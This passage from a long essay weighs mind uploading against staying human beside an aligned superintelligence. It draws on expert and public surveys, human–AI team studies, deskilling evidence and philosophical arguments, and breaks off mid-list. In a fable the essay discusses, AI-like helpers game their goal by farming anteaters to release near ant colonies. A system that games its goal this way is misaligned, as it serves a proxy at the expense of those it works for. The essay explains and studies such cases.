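Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. They emailed 273 people who had published on how brains physically store memories, and 33 responded (12.1%). They also emailed 3,830 people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 responded (7.3%). About a quarter of the respondents did not finish the survey.

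The researchers described aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes, and told participants to assume it had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal. They then asked how likely the brain was to "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%.

Respondents also estimated the chance that someone could in theory build an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. Given a detailed map of the brain's structure, but recordings of brain activity only from other animals of the same species, their median estimate was 40%. It rose to 62% with recordings from the same animal. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people already in storage, since nobody recorded their neurons, but it assumes far better preservation than most of them received.

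The 41% and 40% figures are oddly close. Emulating an animal with all its memories requires much more information than recovering a few of them, so it ought to be clearly less likely. Many participants were probably giving a general impression of whether this sort of thing could work.

The neuroscientists disagreed sharply on the memory question. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few held views close to the 41% median. Respondents tended to expect their colleagues to give estimates similar to their own. The memory researchers had a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), but so few of them took part that the difference could be due to chance.

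Most participants (70.5%) agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, which good preservation keeps. Doubt remains about whether a scanner could read those memories from structure alone. When asked what else might be necessary, participants most often chose a record of changing brain activity (46.5%). Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, thinks a wiring diagram is not enough even for a worm, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings from living worms.

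Participants also estimated when someone would first emulate various species. Their median dates for a 50% chance of success were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The researchers did not tell them to assume that superintelligence would arrive first. djbinder's estimate of roughly a year or more after AGI does cover that situation.

### Doctors on revival

The same three researchers put a related question to American doctors in October 2025. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports answers from members of Sermo, an online platform that checks doctors' credentials. The survey has no ordinary response rate because any member could see the invitation. Of the 382 doctors who began the main survey, 334 completed it properly, and the researchers rejected another 41 for finishing in under three minutes.

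The doctors read about an elderly patient who had asked for preservation, suffered a cardiac arrest and went through the procedure within minutes. Brain imaging and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses, with the important molecules still in place. The researchers asked how likely it was that much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality had survived, so that revival might be possible "even in the distant future". The median estimate was 25.5%. On a simpler question, 27.9% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% found it implausible.

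The commonly quoted one-in-four chance therefore applies to an ideal patient, not to anyone now in storage. If a real patient had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of such a good result, and any worse result ruled out revival, the overall chance would be about 5%. The risk that the storage company goes bankrupt, or that nobody in the future chooses to revive the patient, would lower it further.

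Gizmodo reported a much more optimistic median of 72% among neurosurgeons. The paper gives medians of about 20% to 30% across specialties, and the researchers warn that the groups are too small to compare. They also capped the number of neurosurgeons at 40, so the 72% figure deserves little weight.

Doctors were more willing to help patients who want preservation than to believe it would work. In the survey, 70.7% would allow a dying patient to take a blood thinner purely to improve preservation. For patients who choose assisted dying, 44.3% thought it should be legal to start preservation while the patient is unconscious but the heart is still beating, and 28.8% disagreed. Starting then would remove the delay after the heart stops, which has damaged many human brains.

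The researchers have a stake in the subject. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of preservation, and Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation ("biostasis" is another word for preservation). Their invitation to the neuroscience survey mentioned only memory, which was a good way to avoid favouring people already interested in preservation. The invitation to doctors named preservation in its title, so doctors curious about it may have been more likely to take part. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, which could mean either that knowledge makes people more confident or that enthusiasts read more about it.

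I would trust these surveys to show that many experts take revival seriously and that they disagree widely.

 

### Philosophers on whether an upload survives

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers whether a revived person would be the original, which neither of the earlier groups was judging. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The item read "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About a thousand people answered it, and twice as many chose death as survival.

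Specialists were somewhat more hopeful, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks the answers down by field. The remaining respondents in each row gave some other answer, for example that they were undecided.

| Group | Respondents | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,016 | 27% | 54% |
| Philosophy of mind | 91 | 34% | 52% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 37 | 35% | 51% |
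| Philosophy of computing and information | 19 | 47% | 42% |
| Decision theory | 12 | 42% | 8% |

The samples in the last two rows are too small to show much. Nine philosophers of computing chose survival and eight chose death, and only one decision theorist (8%) chose death. The philosophers of mind are a more useful group, and just over half of them chose death.

The wording doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or destructive, and a philosopher who pictured slicing might have answered differently about gradual replacement.

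The survey also had a question about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. The result was much closer, with 35% choosing survival and 40% death. Both cases involve copying, so some philosophers seem to have an extra worry about becoming digital, perhaps because they doubt a computer could be conscious.

People who support cryonics are less troubled. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. It calls this baffling and asks whether respondents would really accept a 1% risk of dying now as readily as a 1% risk to that distant upload. But people who hope for revival have good reason to hold this view, and those who don't hold it are less likely to sign up for cryonics.

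### The public on uploading and brain implants

Research on public attitudes to uploading began by asking whether people morally approve of it. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues found in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018) that people who knew more science fiction approved of uploading more, while older people and those more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. Laakasuo later told PsyPost that his group had replicated the disgust result many times and still could not explain it.

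In these studies, people who were more anxious about dying tended to approve of uploading, and so did people who condemned suicide. The studies described a destructive procedure, so those who condemned suicide apparently did not see uploading as a form of it. A later study of 1,007 people found the least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered. Perhaps they saw less need for a technological afterlife. These findings are about moral approval, though, and someone can approve of uploading without wanting to do it.

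Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, came closer to asking what people want. They recruited 128 people through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. The participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a website about two fictional uploads, Nathan and Simon. Nathan, from the television series *Upload*, lives as an avatar in a virtual world, while Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has a physical body. Before using the website, just under a third said they were very or extremely aware of uploading, and opinion was slightly favourable overall.

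When participants were asked how they would want to exist as uploads, just over half chose a physical body, and many others said it would depend on the body. An avatar was the least popular choice, and a robot body did not appeal much either. Participants saw staying connected to loved ones as the main benefit of uploading. Biological rejuvenation would give them much of what they wanted from uploading, since they would keep a body and could stay with their families.

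Thornton and colleagues report that views of uploading have become more favourable over the last few years, and that more people say they would upload if their body were dying. A paid online sample of 128 people is too small and unusual to establish a national trend, but the question about a dying body is still informative because it presents uploading as the alternative to death.

Larger polls have asked about related technologies. In a 2022 report, the Pew Research Center found that 78% of American adults would not want a brain chip to help them process information better, while 20% would. 56% thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reports that the survey had 10,260 participants and that six in ten would consider a chip they could switch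 on and off. People evidently care a great deal about being able to switch the chip off, an option that destructive scanning cannot offer.

In a British poll, YouGov (2025) asked 7,352 adults to imagine humanity as a single connected mind, with no crime or conflict but also no free will. Apparently, about 60% thought this would be worse than the present and 11% thought it would be better. The question did not involve AI, and anyone who values free will has an obvious reason to reject the scenario, so the poll is poor evidence about views on milder ways of joining minds.

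In the PhilPapers Survey, 45% of the philosophers who answered a question about immortality said they would choose it, and 41% said they would not. However, many of them had volunteered to answer extra questions. Among those who received this question at random, 37% said yes and 44% said no.

### Separating the wish to upload from the wish to live

None of these surveys had people assume that an aligned superintelligence could keep them healthy in their own bodies. Without that assumption, a person who says yes to uploading may just mean that they don't want to die. The link between death anxiety and support for uploading fits that explanation, as does the interest in uploading from a dying body. If it is right, much of the demand for uploading would disappear once rejuvenation worked.

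A better survey would divide people at random into two groups. The first would get this question:

> Suppose a trustworthy AI can keep your body young and healthy and help you with anything you want to do. You could instead become an upload. The upload would still be you, and you would live equally long either way. Would you want to become one?

The second group would read the same question, except that in their version the AI could not save their body and they would soon die unless they uploaded. The difference between the groups would measure how much of the interest in uploading comes from wanting to stay alive. If 50% of the second group said yes and 10% of the first did, the wish to survive would account for 40 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about four points.

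The question needs to specify equal lifespans. Otherwise, people might choose uploading for its backups, and the fear of death would affect their answers again. The promise that the upload "would still be you" is harder to enforce, since some people will not believe it. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, said, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts," so she might reject the premise. The survey should therefore ask afterwards whether people accepted it, and report the answers of those who did and those who did not separately.

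Anyone in the first group who said yes should also explain what they would do as an upload. The interviewer could then offer the nearest biological alternative, such as a remote-controlled body for someone who wants to explore dangerous places, and ask whether they would still upload. A second yes would be the best evidence that uploading keeps a purpose after aligned superintelligence arrives, although some people might change their minds after learning more about either option.

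Even if only 1% of eight billion people still wanted to upload, that would be 80 million people.

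## Observation: how people fare beside machines that outperform them

Some people who still wanted to upload might fear being left behind. If AI does all the hard thinking, biological humans might stop understanding how their world works, lose skills they no longer need, and find that nobody cares what they can do. Nobody has lived beside a superintelligence, but chess players have spent about twenty years beside programs they can't beat, and doctors and mathematicians now work with AI that outperforms them at parts of their jobs.

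### How humans stopped being useful in chess teams

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov responded by inventing Advanced Chess, in which both players consult a computer during the game. He and Veselin Topalov drew the first such match 3–3 in 1998, according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of human-computer chess. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs. Between 2005 and 2008, mixed teams known as centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in these events, according to *Modeling the Centaur*.

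The human members usually weren't better at chess than their programs, but they helped by managing them. They chose a move when two engines recommended different ones, and they could make an engine search a promising line more deeply. Some early engines also handled long endgames badly, so a human could take over the planning.

All this depended on engines having weaknesses that a person could recognize. Overruling an engine helps the team only if the human is usually right when the two disagree. As engines improved, the positions where a human knew better became rarer and harder to spot. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, even the strongest grandmasters eventually became a hindrance.

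TechSpot gives the rating of Stockfish, a leading engine, as about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player in history. In the chess rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. With a gap of 800, that is about one point in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but nobody disputes who would win.

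The same thing happens outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, the combinations beat humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combinations did better than either alone when humans were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

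Two of the tasks below come from one experiment, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both. The third comes from a trial with 50 doctors, described in Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* The doctors working without AI could still use conventional reference materials.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
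| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing difficult written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, both are wrong about a bird in 5% of cases (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 95% of the time, and the real teams came close. For hotel reviews, the same calculation gives a maximum of 88%. The teams were right 69% of the time and would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

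Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment measures how readily people follow bad advice, not how often this happens in hospitals.

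The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a job, which is also how the centaurs worked.

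Some doctors now expect their profession to follow chess. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes an article in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that AI alone may soon outperform doctors, even those using AI, at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. AI also doesn't outperform doctors in every specialty. A review of 11 studies found that AI and dermatologists were about equally good at diagnosing melanoma (HealthDay, 2026).

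### Go players improved, and some doctors may have got worse

A person who can't help a machine during a game can still learn from it afterwards. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined professional play before and after that win. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with their chance after the program's preferred move. If a player's move left them with a 48% chance and the program's choice would have given 52%, the move was four percentage points worse.

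According to Kowatek's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, the quality of Go players' decisions was roughly flat for 66 years, then began to rise after the AI victories of 2016 and 2017. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were linked with better decisions only after superhuman AI appeared. Shin and colleagues think the programs may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

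Because an AI did the scoring, a player who memorized the openings an AI rates highest would score better without necessarily understanding why they work. The improved moves do win more often, but the study can't show how much of the improvement comes from insight.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares examinations without AI from before and after the doctors had got used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years in medicine.

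In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those that used AI. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that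 the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

The results from days when the AI was on are another reason for doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. If the system helps at all, loss of unaided skill can't easily explain that drop, but busier clinics or different patients might.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least five millimetres across. Among less experienced doctors, that share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI,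 then fell to 36.3% without it. Among experienced doctors, it stayed at around 27% or 28%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI completely by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, and a lapse in attention might disappear once doctors no longer expect help. But people living with a superintelligence would be in the Polish doctors' position, since the AI would always be available.

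Relying on AI may be worse for people who are first learning a skill. Scientific American describes a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, some with an AI assistant. Anthropic reported that those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the code afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

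That fits what happened in Go. Professional players study with AI but have to play without it, so they need to understand and remember what they learn. The colonoscopy system, by contrast, did part of the doctor's visual search. An aligned superintelligence could help in either way, and people who wanted to keep a skill could ask it to coach them and then let them work without help.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

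In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper. Fourteen months later, an AI system proved a conjecture named after him.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reported that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof came with a certificate from Lean and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

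Lean is a program that checks proofs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already verified. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. A person still has to check that the formal theorem states the intended claim. If the definition of a prime number accidentally includes 1, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

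The conjecture's history shows why checking is useful. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a 19-page proof. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, welcomed it before he had studied it carefully, and he planned to read it and understand every step. The proof did not settle the conjecture, which stayed open for seven more years.

But a certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Someone who understands a proof can say which idea makes it work and try that idea on a different problem. This distinction is older than AI mathematics. In 2020, Fields Medalist Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own proofs because he still had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean and simplified it, "without fully understanding the proof", according to Lean's creator, de Moura. Scholze said the software had helped in finding a way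 through the argument, so checking can also help people understand.

Experts had a strong reason to study the Aaronson-Ambainis proof because they had wanted an answer for years. Most AI-written proofs won't get that much attention. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

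About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody has to check the remaining 400 or so in another way. Understanding all the manuscripts would take much longer. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years. Mathematicians can divide the work, but many of the papers probably have only a handful of qualified readers, and the next batch could be larger.

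Finding a proof can already cost less than paying someone to understand it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that an earlier set of ten solutions cost an average of about $200 each in computing, which would pay a senior professional for about an hour. The same article mentions the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians warned in June that AI companies were bypassing peer review and threatening the integrity of proof.

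People and companies are trying to close the gap. OpenAI published a walkthrough of the model's reasoning with each of those ten solutions. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the company Axiom has its system produce a full proof in Lean, which human mathematicians then explain in writing for other people. Better AI might make explanations easier to follow as well as proofs easier to find. So far, experts seem able to understand an important AI proof when they set aside the time, but they can't keep up with everything AI proves.

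### People still watch people

People still play and follow elite chess, even though engines outperform them. TechSpot describes how top players prepare with engines, then rely on surprise and psychology during games, where engines are banned. The New Atlantis reports that fans followed Carlsen's match at the 2018 world championship in London while stronger programs played each other online. Interest in human chess clearly hasn't collapsed, but neither article compares audiences before and after engines became superhuman, so they can't show whether it has grown or shrunk.

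Some players mind being outperformed by machines more than spectators do. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat. Other professionals kept playing, and they played better than before by Shin and colleagues' measure.

Games are a favourable case for humans, because the result of a chess match has no practical use and people watch to see what humans can do. A patient, however, wants any adenoma found and has little reason to prefer that a human find it. Demand for a human skill is therefore much more likely to disappear if people value the skill only for its results.

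### A faithful upload would lose too

Uploading alone would not have let any of these people keep up. A faithful upload of Lee would lose to AlphaGo just as he did, and a faithful upload of a doctor would still tend to stop looking carefully when a machine is helping. A mathematician who couldn't follow a proof before being uploaded still wouldn't be able to follow it afterward. Whether it is bad to be outperformed is a separate, philosophical question, but if it is, the remedy has to be enhancement.

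The simplest enhancement is speed, and djbinder's estimates imply that an upload on current chips could think about five times faster than a biological human. If each doubling of thinking time added 100 points to a chess player's rating, which is probably generous, this speedup of about 2.3 doublings would add 230 points, less than a third of Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. Speed would be more useful for reading proofs. One sped-up expert could get through OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in under three years, but five biological experts could do the same.

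To keep up with a superintelligence in the hardest subjects, a person would need a better mind as well as a faster one. A biological human might get part of the way with genetic or medical enhancement, or with an AI teacher that can find simpler explanations. Bostrom argues that even a greatly improved biological cortex couldn't approach the limits of machine hardware, which is a reason to think some people would eventually have to upload to go further. We can't test that argument by looking at chess, Go, medicine or mathematics, because everyone in those fields still has an ordinary human brain.

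## Philosophical argument: becoming superintelligent or being served by a superintelligence

Some people mind when machines outperform them, and one response is to become as capable as the machines. Chalmers thinks anyone who wants to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological minds will probably have to give up their biological core eventually, through gradual replacement or scanning. The other response is to stay human and let an aligned superintelligence do what people ask of it.

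Arguments for becoming superintelligent appeal to three wishes: to steer one's own future (agency), to grasp what is going on (understanding), and to have one's efforts matter (relevance). An AI that did less than it could might satisfy some of these wishes but not others.

### Agency: who steers the future

In *Amputation of Destiny*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares life among superintelligences to being a minor character in a story. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children fight the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her and could have led the armies without them. Yudkowsky sees the same fault in the Culture, Iain Banks's fictional society, where superintelligent "Minds" run everything for contented humans. He asks whether readers would prefer the same technology, wealth and lifespan without the Minds, so that humans "stay on as the main characters".

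Yudkowsky doesn't object to minds greater than human, but he wants people to grow into such minds themselves, at a pace that makes for a good life, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. He also wants superintelligences to keep off the playing field of people who remain at human level.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more worried about power. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said that even if AI neither kills people nor props up a tyranny, humans could end up as pets with no say over the universe. He thinks superintelligence will run the world because it is so much more powerful, so the only question is whether it will be AI or human.

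In an essay the year before, Buterin asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. He thought most people, given enough time to talk, could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. But the slave wants to be free and an aligned superintelligence doesn't, so the example is a good reason to worry about the separate problem of failed alignment.

A fully aligned superintelligence could still foresee what people will choose, and it would have the power to overrule them. Foresight alone does little to reduce their freedom. A mother may know that her son will order chocolate ice cream, but the choice is still his because he would get vanilla if he asked for it.

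The problem gets harder when the AI also decides how to present the options. Suppose it can predict that a patient choosing between two operations will pick one if it describes the risks first and the other if it describes the recovery first. It has to start with one or the other, so it will influence her either way. But it could tell her about the effect, show her both versions, or follow a rule that she chose beforehand.

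The AI's power to overrule people is a harder problem to solve. Political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, people living under a well-meaning AI would be free only if it had limits that it couldn't remove by itself, such as other AIs that check it.

Uploading could easily make a person more vulnerable to control. An upload is software, so whoever controls its hardware can pause it or change it. They could also run a copy ahead of time to find out what the original will decide, which nobody can do with a living brain. Enhancement would make the upload harder to fool, but the upload could resist being overruled only if it also had as much power as the superintelligence.

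People could also lose control collectively without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to take part. States needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers. When AI can fill these roles, leaders have less reason to listen to people, even if each AI obeys its owner perfectly. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in another, as when companies with no employees lobby a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages.

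Uploading wouldn't restore this bargaining power, because a government that doesn't need human soldiers wouldn't need uploaded ones either. People would have to rely on rights that don't depend on their usefulness, and on AI that protects those rights for everyone, not just its owners.

Buterin's recent statements give more weight to that kind of protection. *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* summarizes a post that ForkLog dates to 9 February 2026. In the post, he wants to prevent AIs from pushing humans into retirement and human power structures from permanently stripping other people of power. He mentions uploading or merging with AI as a long-term possibility for those who want to keep up with minds that think a million times faster. In May, he discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe while preserving their freedom, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*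 (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a different argument for merging in a 2017 blog post. He thought two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so humans and AI should join the same team. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile commentary, he wrote that merging could mean putting electrodes in our brains, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". An aligned AI would already be on the same team as humans, and befriending a chatbot doesn't require uploading.

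Altman has since made merging sound more optional. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected many people to keep living much as they do now while some "plug in". In May 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" (The Nation, 2026). He also has a business interest in merging, as a co-founder of the brain-computer interface company Merge Labs. The company launched with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

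### Understanding: help that people can't follow

An AI can explain its plans only in terms its listener can grasp. Nobody can give an example of an idea that no human could understand, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe different rules they might follow.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
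|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world, but act only as before | They identify the deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Study the world, but only give the ants information | They can point out food, but can't explain infection |
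| Take only actions that the ants could recognize | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They settle the galaxy to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council argues over this, and engineers prepare to fly some ants at nearly the speed of light |

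Conitzer deliberately leaves out brain enhancement and emulation, so he isn't arguing for uploading. But he points out that the ants would have to be different to understand the options in the last memoir, and this is the best reason here for wanting a larger mind.

The obvious reply is that people have language and science, and can keep learning. Conitzer considers the possibility that talented people could, with a lifetime of study, nearly follow a superintelligence on a single topic and so still help to make decisions. But he suspects that some important things lie beyond human understanding, and mentions that quantum physics still lacks a good intuitive explanation after a century. That example also supports the optimists, since physicists use the theory with great success, whereas no ant can do anything with the theory of infection.

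People can also judge help by its results. A patient can sensibly accept an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, because waking up after painless surgery is easy to recognize as good. Ants could likewise notice that fewer of their nestmates were dying. A superintelligence could therefore use methods that people don't understand, provided that people understand the goal and the superintelligence doesn't cheat the way the anteater farmers do.

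Asking people what they want doesn't help when the result is beyond their concepts, just as an ant couldn't tell humans whether it would like to live in an altered ant hill on another planet. If the humans hold back, the ants miss the opportunity, and if they go ahead, they are guessing what the ants would want. Conitzer allows that people might settle for missing some of what the universe offers. That seems a reasonable choice, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted to know what they were missing.

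### Relevance: efforts that make a difference

Yudkowsky observes that Banks's Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Banks gives some of the humans jobs helping less advanced civilizations, but Yudkowsky thinks this can't justify their lives, since a Mind could do each job better and faster.

Someone's effort is relevant in this sense if the result would have been worse without it. Suppose an aligned superintelligence could cure a disease in 10 days, an enhanced upload in 20 days, and a team of biological humans in 30 years. If the superintelligence starts today, the cure arrives on day 10 whether or not the upload and the humans also work on it. Enhancement makes the upload about 550 times faster than the team, but it doesn't make the upload's effort any more relevant.

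The upload would also have trouble overtaking the AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, asked whether the fastest way to fly from New York to London would be in a plane or in a machine built around a bird. The bird would only get in the way, and Wiblin expects that a human mind inside a superintelligence would too.

Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to specify than flight, and that humans evolved to handle complicated social situations. He compared current AI training, which uses text and video made by humans, to building a plane around a bird. But an AI trained on that material can then think without a human taking part. Wiblin thought hybrids would last only if somebody banned AI that works alone, and such a ban would also make unenhanced people more relevant.

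The AI could also leave some problems for people to solve. But if it left the disease to the biological team, people would die for 30 years so that scientists could feel useful. Yudkowsky himself says that people who need rescue should get it as fast as possible. Leaving people a theorem to prove, a town to design or a planet to explore would do much less harm.

Such projects may seem fake if the AI could finish them in a second. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* favors a remedy Bostrom suggests: zones where the AI doesn't help. A climber who fell there would die. The review asks what should happen if the climber lies in a crevasse, regrets entering the zone and shouts for help. Mathematicians could avoid this problem by asking the AI to withhold its proofs for a century. Their own proofs would then be the only ones anybody had, and nobody would get hurt.

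Other efforts matter because of who makes them. An AI can write a better apology than most people can, but it can't apologize for them. If a grandmother wants her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfil that wish. Biological humans can still do these things however capable AI becomes.

### Bostrom's case for life under deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks how good life could be under deep redundancy, which he also calls a "post-instrumental" condition. He also expects human nature to become malleable. Hammerton's (2024) review contrasts deep redundancy with what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work but people can still exercise and study. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they slept, and AI could edit new knowledge directly into their brains.

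According to Hammerton, one of Bostrom's two main reasons for optimism is that life could be rich enough in other ways to make up for any lack of meaning. People could feel immense pleasure and experience "heartrending beauty", and AI could design challenges that made full use of their abilities.

Bostrom's other reason is that a meaningful life may not require producing anything of value. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which deep redundancy would make impossible. Bostrom replies that a virtuous person can orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a utopia would offer more opportunities for this than the present world does.

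He also lists five defences against futility:

- pleasure
- rich experience, such as a deep appreciation of nature or physics
- activities worth doing for their own sake
- artificial purpose, as when people choose to climb Everest although nobody needs them to
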